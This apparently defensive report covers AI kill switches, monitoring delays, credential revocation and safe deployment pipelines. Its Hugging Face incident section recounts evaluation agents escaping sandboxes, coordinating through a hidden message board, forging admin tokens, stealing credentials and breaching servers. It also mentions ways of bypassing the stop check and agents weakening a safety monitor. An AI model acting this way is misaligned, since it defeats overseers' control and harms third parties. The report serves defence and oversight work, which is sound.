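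The check only covers requests that pass through an engine that performs it. If a team started its own engine on spare accelerators and left the check out, Control Room would have no record of the job and no way to refuse it. The operator therefore has to find unregistered jobs another way, such as by listing the busy accelerators and investigating any that no registered job accounts for. A stricter operator could also prevent the weights of its strongest models from loading into any engine without the check.

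Control Room also doesn't cover the public service, so the 35-second limit doesn't establish how quickly OpenAI could halt ChatGPT. Raj reports that, according to OpenAI, the infrastructure serving its customers is more centralised and already has systems for taking a model down. The separation makes some sense, because a research cluster runs a changing set of experiments that may need stopping one by one, whereas a fault in a public model usually affects everyone who uses that version.

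The evidence that Control Room works comes from OpenAI, which built it. CIOL reported that OpenAI had disclosed no independent results on its performance under different conditions, and no figures for how often it had used the switch or how many interventions had followed false alarms. No independent test is known from other sources. A useful test would measure the delay under heavy traffic and during a long reply. It would also include attempts to bypass the check by re-registering a stopped job under a new identifier or using the identifier of a job that still has permission.

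### Where the 35 seconds come from

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, OpenAI defines the 35-second limit as the maximum time from when a stop instruction reaches Control Room to when "further progress is no longer possible". OpenAI attributes the delay to a caching layer, which it needs because of the volume of requests.

A cache is a short-term store of recent answers. With a cache, the engines don't have to query Control Room before every piece of work, because an engine that has received permission for a job can reuse that answer for a while. If somebody stops the job a moment later, Control Room marks it as stopped, but the engine keeps serving it until the stored permission expires.

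A cache can greatly reduce the number of queries. If an engine receives 100 requests a second from one job, it would send Control Room 3,500 queries over 35 seconds without a cache, and perhaps one with a 35-second cache. A one-second cache would cut the delay but raise the number of queries to 35.

OpenAI says it is working to bring the delay down to zero. Control Room could, for example, send a stop message to every engine at once instead of waiting for each to check again. A careful design would also keep the expiry time in case a message gets lost. A typical stop would then be almost immediate, but the guaranteed maximum delay would still depend on the cache.

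### From the first sign to the halt

The 35 seconds are counted from the arrival of the instruction, and OpenAI's August figures cover the time before that. Its monitoring starts with classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it generates. They flag worrying activity to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring surfacing the activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity.

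Adding Control Room to those targets gives the longest path.

| Stage | Longest time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the first automated flag to an alert | 30 minutes | 49.5% |
| Ruling out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 49.5% |
| Stopping the job | 35 seconds | 1% |
| Total | 60 minutes 35 seconds | 100% |

The switch accounts for 35 of the 3,635 seconds, or 0.96%, so eliminating its delay would barely change the total. Cutting the alert target from 30 minutes to 15 would save 900 seconds, about 26 times as much.

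An agent that takes a step every ten seconds would take 360 steps during the hour in which the monitors and staff worked, and three or four more while Control Room stopped it. A job running 100 such agents in parallel would take 36,000 steps in that hour.

Many cases should go faster, since staff can pause a job as soon as they see that an alarm is real. But some could take longer than the table allows. Both half-hours are targets, and the first begins when monitoring flags the activity, which may be some time after the agent began it. If the classifiers miss the activity, neither half-hour begins. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said after the summer's incidents that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough". Limits on what an agent can reach still apply during the hour before anyone decides to stop it.

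In August OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. Before these changes, it had focused monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and some work with tools had no such monitoring. Control Room covers more than the August rule does, so a job with a weaker model may be easy to stop even though nobody is monitoring it for problems that would justify stopping it.

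#### Letting the monitor pull the switch

Control Room also accepts instructions from monitoring systems. If a monitor stops a job instead of raising the alert, the staff's half-hour disappears and the longest path falls to 30 minutes 35 seconds. Most of that is computer time, which more computing power or better software might shorten.

The drawback is false alarms. Suppose 1,000 jobs run each day, one of them dangerous, and the monitor catches that one but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would stop about ten harmless jobs for every dangerous one. Researchers would soon see stops as a nuisance and press for a less sensitive monitor. Without OpenAI's false-alarm figures, we can't tell whether it faces a similar problem.

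Pausing a session is less disruptive than terminating it, provided the work can resume where it left off. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, trained for long tasks, that failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, then restored it to a limited group with a new monitor that evaluates a session as a whole instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can continue the work if the alarm was false.

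That arrangement makes a sensitive monitor tolerable, but the person who decides whether to resume is also the person who wants the task finished. If the monitor flags a possible breach of a critical boundary, someone with no stake in the task should decide. The monitor could pause the task automatically and keep the agent paused while the safety team takes its half-hour to decide.

OpenAI's monitoring overhead of roughly 20% varies a good deal between workloads. At that rate, a company with 1,000 accelerators running monitored work would need about 200 more for monitoring, or one in six of the total. Monitoring uses this compute every day, even when nothing goes wrong. The company can reduce the overhead by having a lightweight classifier read everything and running the more compute-intensive investigators only when the classifier flags something.

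### The price of failing closed

Raj reports that the inference engines deny all research requests if Control Room, the service that authorises them, becomes unavailable. This design is called fail-closed. A fail-open design would let the work continue without a check.

Control Room fails closed, so an agent that crashes it loses access to its own model. Cached permissions presumably delay this by some seconds, as they do with an ordinary stop. If Control Room failed open, a capable agent could free itself from control by crashing it.

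The drawback is that work is refused whenever Control Room is down. If it were available 99.9% of the time, a respectable figure for an online service, research would lose about 8.8 hours a year. At 99% the loss would be more than three and a half days, and at 99.99% about 53 minutes. The engines' own failures add to these losses. If an engine and Control Room are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are available only 99.8% of the time, which doubles the loss to about 17.5 hours a year.

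A single outage can use up much of that allowance. On 11 December 2024, a change OpenAI made to collect more data about its own systems degraded or took down all its services, and full recovery took four hours and 22 minutes, about half of the 8.8 hours. The outage shows how much of a large computing system a routine change can take down, though it did not involve Control Room, which did not exist.

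Dependence on a central service can also spread further than its designers intended. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty code change, in July 2025, to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. The cluster also managed part of the public service, so the gpt-4.1-mini API had high error rates for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT Search for about 35. Engineers fixed the problem by reverting the change. Anyone who builds a fail-closed check should find out beforehand exactly which work will stop if the check fails.

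Research can tolerate these interruptions fairly easily. A four-hour wait only delays an experiment, and a training run can usually resume from a saved copy. A business that uses a hosted model to answer its customers can't recover those hours, and its own agents may stop halfway through a task. A developer could still fail closed for its most dangerous public capabilities and leave the rest running.

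The greater risk may come from staff. After a few outages, someone under pressure will suggest a bypass that lets urgent jobs run when the authorising service is down. If the developer allows one, it needs to record each use and prevent agents from using the bypass. Otherwise the system is fail-open, even though it appears fail-closed on most days.

### Stops in the hardware

Control Room and the engine that performs its check are both software, so an agent that took over the machine running the engine could, in principle, remove the check. Networks that keep agents away from such machines make this harder, but the NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

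In September 2025, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for safeguards in the hardware itself: real-time kill switches built into AI clusters, sensors that detect abnormal behaviour, and secure execution paths in the processors, meaning protected routes for running code. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports his argument that much safety work happens in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that people can pull the plug on it, though he did not claim that they can't.

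Fourteen months after those proposals, OpenAI announced Control Room, which acts in the inference software. Its speed is therefore not evidence that anyone has built the hardware Ho described.

The Indian Express lists Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and Nvidia, whose Sentry dates from September 2026, among the firms that have developed kill switches. The term can describe a stop at any of the five places in the table, so a chip company's product may not act in the chip. A buyer should find out where the stop acts and whether it still works after an attacker has taken over the machine's main software, and someone other than the seller should have tested both.

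A hardware switch would also have trouble stopping one job without stopping others. The accelerator does arithmetic for whichever requests the engine sends it and receives no information about which job they belong to. To stop a single job, the hardware would need the engine to label the work, so it would depend on the software it was supposed to back up. Without labels, it could only stop the whole chip or cluster.

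A check in the inference engine can halt individual misbehaving jobs, many times a year if needed, without disturbing the others. A hardware stop would be for the rare case in which the operator no longer trusts the engine and losing everything on the cluster is acceptable. Until such hardware exists and has been tested, the operator's fallback is to disconnect the cluster's network and cut its power by ordinary means. Staff need to know which switches to use, and to have practised using them at a time when losing the cluster's other work was acceptable.

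## Issuing and revoking credentials

Cancelling a credential stops a deployed system from using a service while leaving the machines that run it on. The developer usually issues access credentials, which let people and their software reach the model. The owners of other systems, such as a bank account or a mail server, issue action credentials, which let an agent work on those systems. Revoking one kind of credential leaves the other in force.

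| | Access credentials | Action credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Accounts, API keys, verified organisations | Bank keys, email tokens, database passwords |
| What revocation stops | New requests to the model from that customer | New actions on that service |
| What it leaves running | Programs the agent has started; the customer's keys to other services | The model; the agent's access to every other service |

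An API key is a secret string that a customer's program sends with each request. A verified organisation is a customer whose identity the developer has checked, usually before letting it use a more sensitive model. These let the developer revoke access narrowly or broadly, by cancelling one leaked key, closing an account or withdrawing an organisation's access to one model. But the developer can only exclude a particular group of users if it can identify them. Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026 because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. A banned customer may also return under a false name, which matters most when someone is using fraudulent accounts to copy a model's abilities.

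Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices, and the agent has a key to the company's bank account. If the model's developer closes the company's account with it, the bank key still works, so a company that runs its own harness can connect another supplier's model and keep paying invoices. If the bank cancels the key instead, the agent can still send emails and look for another way to finish its task. An operator who suspects the agent should both shut off the model and have the key cancelled, because the agent may have left a copy of the key where another program can read it.

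### Giving each agent an identity

The easiest way to set up the payment agent is to give it the clerk's login. The bank's records then show the clerk making every payment, and nobody can cut off the agent without locking out the clerk. Similarly, when twenty agents share a key, the records don't show which agent acted, and revoking the key cuts off all twenty.

In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity. A workable procedure has six steps.

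1. **Identify each agent separately.** Give every agent its own keys or certificates and enter it in a registry with its approved role. Services should refuse any agent or key missing from the registry, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. A sub-agent that reads invoices for the payment agent needs its own entry.
2. **Grant the narrowest permissions.** The payment agent needs to pay approved invoices to known suppliers, up to a limit. It doesn't need to add suppliers or change their account numbers, and it should never be able to change its own permissions.
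3. **Keep lifetimes short.** A credential should expire when the job ends, and any extra right for a sub-task should end with the sub-task. Expiry works even when nobody has noticed a problem.
4. **Issue from one place.** With a central issuer, staff responding to an alarm know where to cancel an agent's credentials. The agencies also want a central service to decide whether to allow each request.
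5. **List every place a token works.** For each credential, record which services accept it, which agents can use it, who issued it and how to reach that issuer at night.
6. **Rehearse revocation.** Cancel a test agent's credentials, try them at every service on the list, and time how long it takes until the last one refuses. Check that the other agents are still working.

Narrow permissions matter because revoking credentials doesn't undo what an agent has already done. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, even though the insider has no authority over them. Revoking the agent's credentials afterwards wouldn't restore the logs, but limiting its permissions to installing patches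 would have prevented the deletion.

A company with 1,000 agents that each need separate credentials for five services has 5,000 credentials to track, which is too many to manage by hand. A central issuer is an attractive target because anyone who takes it over can create any credential. Its own keys therefore need stronger protection than any agent's, and no agent should be able to reach the machine that holds them.

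It is unclear how many organisations give each agent an identity, or how quickly they could revoke one. The standards are unsettled. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still at the stage of a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November. The responses show strong interest but are little evidence of what organisations do in practice. In summer 2026, one of the best-funded AI companies was still sharing a single credential among many of its agents.

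### Why a revoked token may still work

A service can check a token in two ways. It can query the issuer every time, in which case a cancellation takes effect at the next request. Or it can check the token on its own, by verifying the issuer's signature and comparing the expiry time written in the token with its clock. This is faster and works even when the issuer is down, but a cancellation doesn't reach the service, so it accepts the token until it expires.

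Suppose each token lasts 60 minutes. After an operator revokes an agent's access, the agent can continue until its current token expires, which may take anywhere from almost no time to almost the full hour. The average is 30 minutes if the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life. The table compares other lifetimes for 1,000 agents with one token each, and counts the steps available to an agent that acts every ten seconds.

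| Token lifetime | Longest delay | Average delay | Steps in the longest delay | Tokens issued per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 360 | 1,000 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 90 | 4,000 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 30 | 12,000 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 6 | 60,000 |

Issuing 12,000 tokens an hour, or three to four a second, is a light load for a modern server. The bigger drawback of short tokens is that agents depend on the issuer. If it fails for ten minutes, all the agents with five-minute tokens will have stopped by the fifth minute. With 60-minute tokens that expire at evenly spread times, only about one agent in six will lose access before the issuer recovers. Short tokens share this drawback with a fail-closed switch, which also stops agents when the system controlling it fails.

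The delay adds to the time it takes to decide. OpenAI's targets allow up to an hour between the first automated flag and a decision to stop. A 60-minute token could extend that to two hours, while a five-minute token would add at most five minutes.

An operator can set different credential lifetimes for different actions. The payment agent could read invoices with an hour-long token, while the bank queries the issuer before each payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend requiring fresh proof of identity before every privileged action. They also warn against stale permissions, using another hypothetical case in which an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, so it can still use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time. The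 attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Many systems also give an agent a longer-lived credential for obtaining new tokens. If the operator cancels only the current token, the agent can fetch another, so the operator has to cancel the longer-lived credential as well. Some access tokens also last too long. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company's internal package service issued access tokens on 9 July 2026 that were valid for one year. A service that checked only their expiry dates would have accepted them until July 2027.

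### The Hugging Face incident as a case in revocation

The incident began in ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to the models customers use. The sandboxes were meant to have no internet access, but the models could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted itself.

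By design, many of these workloads shared an Artifactory credential, so OpenAI couldn't revoke it for one agent without revoking it for the rest. The credential also allowed more than installing packages, and from May agents used it to leave each other messages in the service, without needing to exploit any flaw. A narrower permission might have prevented that.

Warnings came as early as late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory and created their own account. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation and decided they didn't need to stop it. Separate credentials would have let staff cut off the agents involved, but they might not have done so, since they saw no need to stop the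 run.

#### The first revocation

Heavy agent traffic brought Artifactory down on 4 July. The next day responders found the unauthorised account and concluded that someone had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the route to administrator access. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists the revocation under 8 July, but the technical report dates it to 5 July.

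Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. That day they also set up a new message board, using a function that required no credential. Revoking the old credentials had stopped the agents from using them, but the agents no longer needed them. OpenAI had treated the episode as a break-in at one service. The leaders handling it didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, so the evaluations restarted with agents that still had a reason to get out and had already learned to work together. Before restoring access, a team should find out what the agents wanted the revoked credentials for.

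#### Credentials left in public

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed writing to the platform, and shared them on the message board. The agent wrote "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!" in its reasoning. Hugging Face had issued these credentials, so OpenAI's revocation five days earlier could not have affected them.

Agents had also found a leaked credential that nobody had cancelled, for a customer's account at a storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They used the account from 9 to 13 July to store data and more credentials. Between 11 and 13 July, they combined their access with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its production servers. From there they collected credentials for its private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform, as well as dozens of third-party API keys.

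One agent reasoned that it and the other agents were attacking Hugging Face with a "leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", yet the work continued. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a different agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as authorisation. Others refused to take part. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cryptographically signing authorised commands, which would let software reject a "GO" from an agent with no authority to give it. The service that carries out the command would have to check the signature, since an agent trying to continue might ignore a failed check.

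#### Two companies revoking the same credentials

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, the company announced that it had revoked the affected credentials and issued replacements. It had also begun replacing credentials more widely as a precaution, and it advised users to replace their own tokens.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out which credentials the intruder had touched, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial hosted models it tried first had blocked the material as dangerous, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Anyone who may need to revoke credentials quickly should check beforehand that their analysis tools will accept the logs.

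OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's agents were moving through its internal systems, and its monitoring finally led to a full response.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | Monitoring tool flags unusual identity-related activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen tokens and cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
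| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account in Artifactory |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the secrets included credentials for sensors in OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, and the agent's administrator account lasted about eight hours. With delays that long, cutting a token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes would have made little difference to the response. It would still have helped because a stored token is useless to whoever reads it after it expires.

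OpenAI began revoking the affected credentials on 19 July, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. An account created with a stolen credential can keep working after the credential is revoked, so responders have to search for such accounts separately.

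The agents could also create credentials. On 13 July they obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens, and forged administrator tokens that the service accepted. On 19 July agents running a different internal model recovered the key material from files left over from the earlier activity and regained administrator access. Cancelling one forged token achieves little when the agent can make another, so the operator has to replace the signing key, which also invalidates the legitimate tokens signed with it.

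Later on 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them in response to a break-in on its own systems. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies learned from this request that they had been investigating the same incident.

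#### What OpenAI changed

Over the following days, OpenAI shut down all work involving the research model's family and blocked ExploitGym from running. Its technical report concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain essential, but that no one should rely on any single control. Safeguards should be independent enough that an agent has to defeat several at once. The July revocation, for example, replaced the credentials but left the network route through Artifactory open.

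The company is also extending its monitoring of identity and permission changes across its research systems and adding "deception-based tripwires". A common tripwire is a decoy credential that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it is a strong sign of an intruder. Decoys would work well against agents that search their surroundings for keys, although a capable agent might learn to recognise them.

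OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch new kinds.

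### Credentials that someone else issued

A developer can revoke credentials it issued itself, but for any others it must tell the issuer which ones to revoke. In July, OpenAI first had to find out what its agents had taken, and then needed help from several other organisations.

| Credential | Who could cancel it | What OpenAI needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Artifactory credential | OpenAI | Which workloads would lose access |
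| Accounts the agents created in Artifactory | OpenAI | That the accounts existed |
| Forged Artifactory tokens | OpenAI, by replacing the signing key | That the key had leaked |
| Exposed tokens of Hugging Face users | Hugging Face or the users | Which tokens the agents had found |
| API keys taken from Hugging Face | The companies that issued them | Which keys the agents had taken, and from whom |

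The last two rows are the hardest. OpenAI could name some of the Hugging Face credentials only because it had preserved the files where the agents kept them. If the agents had deleted those files, OpenAI would have had to reconstruct the list from its logs or rely on Hugging Face to find them. A developer should therefore record every credential its agents use, including ones it never gave them. The record should contain a fingerprint of each credential (a short code computed from it) rather than the credential itself, because otherwise the log becomes another place to steal keys from.

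Credentials that agents have taken remain unsafe after the agents are halted. During the incident, agents placed some of Hugging Face's production secrets in public locations, where outsiders might have found them, so those secrets needed replacing even if every agent had already stopped. The same was true of the 14 user tokens, which anyone could have found in the public dataset before OpenAI's agents arrived.

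An issuer has more power here than the developer, but it must decide how widely to use it. Hugging Face could cancel the tokens it knew were compromised and advise other users to replace theirs, but any compromised token it missed would keep working until its owner acted. Cancelling every user's token would have closed that gap but broken many legitimate programs. Better records of what each token did help an issuer identify which ones to cancel.

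Some services require no credential. One of the systems the agents exploited was a test application that a customer had put on Modal, a cloud computing company. According to OpenAI's report, the application required no authentication, so OpenAI had no credential to revoke or to ask Modal to revoke. It could only block the agents' route to the application or stop the agents.

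## Controlling the pipeline that updates the model

Anyone who can change a deployed model's weights, system prompt, filters or routing has control over the system, just as someone who can stop it does. An engineer at the company that developed the model could delete the payment agent's instruction to pay only approved invoices, turn off the filter that catches unfamiliar account numbers, or route the clerk's requests to a weaker model. The agent would keep running on valid credentials, and the clerk might not notice any change.

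Training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Editing a system prompt requires no training.

A deployment pipeline has to block unapproved changes and catch mistakes in approved ones. In spring 2025, xAI failed to block an unapproved change, and OpenAI failed to catch a mistake in a change it had approved.

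### One change, from proposal to full service

Suppose an engineer wants to add a line to the payment agent's system prompt so that it stops asking the clerk to confirm payments to regular suppliers. A careful pipeline would handle the change roughly as follows.

1. The engineer writes down the new line, the reason for it and what could go wrong. A reviewer reads it together with the rest of the prompt, and automated tests run the agent on old invoices, including some fraudulent ones.
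2. The build system packages the prompt, filters, code and model version as one release (the artefact), computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint. Any later edit would change the fingerprint, and the signature would no longer match.
3. A second person approves that exact fingerprint. The serving machines refuse to load a release that lacks the signature or the approval, so the engineer can't put the change into service alone.
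4. The new release goes to 1% of customers, often called the canary group. Everyone else stays on the old one.
5. Staff compare the two groups on measures they chose beforehand, such as wrong payments and complaints from clerks.
6. If the results are good, staff expand the release to 10% of customers, then half, then all, waiting at each stage for slower problems to appear.
7. The old release stays loaded and ready as the rollback point. On-call staff can return to it, and only to it, without waiting for a second approver.

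The size of the canary group limits which failures staff can detect. Suppose the service handles 10 million requests a day and 1% of them normally go wrong. If the canary group sends 100,000 of those requests, staff should expect about 1,000 failures, give or take 30 or so by chance. If the new release raises the failure rate to 1.2%, they will see about 1,200 on the first day, far more than chance would explain. But a disaster that happens once in a million requests would occur about once every ten days in the canary group and ten times a day in full service. Staff have to look for such rare disasters with deliberate tests before the release.

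### GPT-4o: an approved change that went wrong

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, went through expert review and a trial with a small number of users, but it still made the model sycophantic. GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The timeline comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and, for the last day, from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

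| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving; changed the system prompt late that night as a quick remedy |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Had finished the rollback for free users, with paying users to follow that day |

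The results of OpenAI's automated behaviour tests looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to favourable results from the users in the trial.

Those results were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and OpenAI's trials use the same ratings as one of their measures, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

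Holding the update at 10% of users until Sunday would have limited the damage, because about a tenth as many people would have received it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), so even a tenth of them would probably have complained enough for the company to notice the problem.

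OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes offer early versions to volunteers, and publish known limitations with each update.

OpenAI kept the last promise in October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. The model's score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. OpenAI published these results and released the update. Disclosure helps users judge the trade-off, but it is a weaker safeguard than deciding before testing how much worse a release may get.

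### Grok: a change that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok bot on the social network X, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated matters, such as a baseball player's salary. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI didn't say in the statement who this was or how they had done it.

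According to The Decoder, the company restored the previous prompt. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, so it had some warning that one person could alter the prompt.

xAI announced that it would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. It would also publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The value of the first measure depends on how xAI enforces it. An employee can ignore a written rule, but if the serving machines reject any prompt that lacks a second person's approval, the employee also has to defeat the machines.

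Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt on 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, lawmakers asked which checks the company had put in place since May. Even a well-enforced two-person rule might not have prevented the second incident, because it stops an employee acting alone but not a bad instruction that both people approve.

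Publishing Grok's prompts was also of limited use. Willison pointed out that the published history didn't include a line xAI blamed for the July posts. Staff uploaded the prompts by hand, and he recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

### Claude Code: three changes that passed every check

In spring 2026 Anthropic made three changes that noticeably worsened its coding tool, Claude Code, without changing any model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates.

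| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster replies | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| A prompt instruction limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The bug in the second change made Claude forget why it was doing things. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, had made the bug hard to reproduce. The prompt instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests during its investigation, and one of them showed a 3% drop in performance.

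The changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like random variation. Staged rollout can cause the same confusion, so staff need a record of which version each user had and when.

For every change to Claude Code's prompt, Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model and removes lines one by one to measure their effects. It will add waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable, and more employees will use the public version. Anthropic also tried its AI code reviewer on the faulty changes. Given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 missed it. The result is promising, but Anthropic already knew these changes were faulty, so the trial doesn't show how often the reviewer would raise false alarms on ordinary work.

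An AI reviewer shouldn't have sole authority to approve changes to the systems that monitor it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised additional reviews and stricter safety requirements after its agents weakened an internal monitor during coding tasks.

### What a rollback needs

A developer can only roll back to a version that still runs. It must keep the old weights and the prompt, filters and code used with them, and it needs enough spare accelerators to load the old version while the new one is still serving users. OpenAI took a day to roll back GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. A prompt change is much quicker, so it was a good first remedy on the Sunday night.

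The old version also has to work with whatever has changed since. If the new payment agent has been saving supplier records in a new format, the old one may misread them. Staff can also lose track of which old components are still needed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that engineers removed a workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the fault behind it. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and once it was removed, Claude sometimes excluded the most likely next word from its options. Anthropic rolled back the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after users reported problems that matched this fault.

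Staff should agree on the trigger beforehand. For the payment agent, it might be an hour of wrong payments at twice the old version's rate. Without a trigger, people have to argue about whether a problem is real while it continues, and whoever built the new version will usually want more time. Some triggers can be automatic. After the faulty change that disrupted ChatGPT Search in July 2025, OpenAI began work on a "circuit breaker" to protect its services from large unintended changes.

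A rollback restores only the software. According to Infobae, one person wrote on Reddit that the sycophantic ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. Restoring the earlier model did not correct that advice. Grok's replies about South Africa stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but people had already shared screenshots. A faulty version may also have saved notes or memories that the restored version will read, so staff need to find and correct those separately.

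### Signing, provenance and attestation

The pipeline's checks depend on knowing that the release in service is the one people approved. Three kinds of technical evidence help with this.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The file hasn't changed since someone signed it with a particular key | That the file is safe, or that the key's owner was the one using it |
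| Provenance record | Which source code and build process the file came from | That nobody had tampered with the process |
| Remote attestation | Which software a distant machine has loaded | That the software is free of flaws, or that other machines run the same thing |

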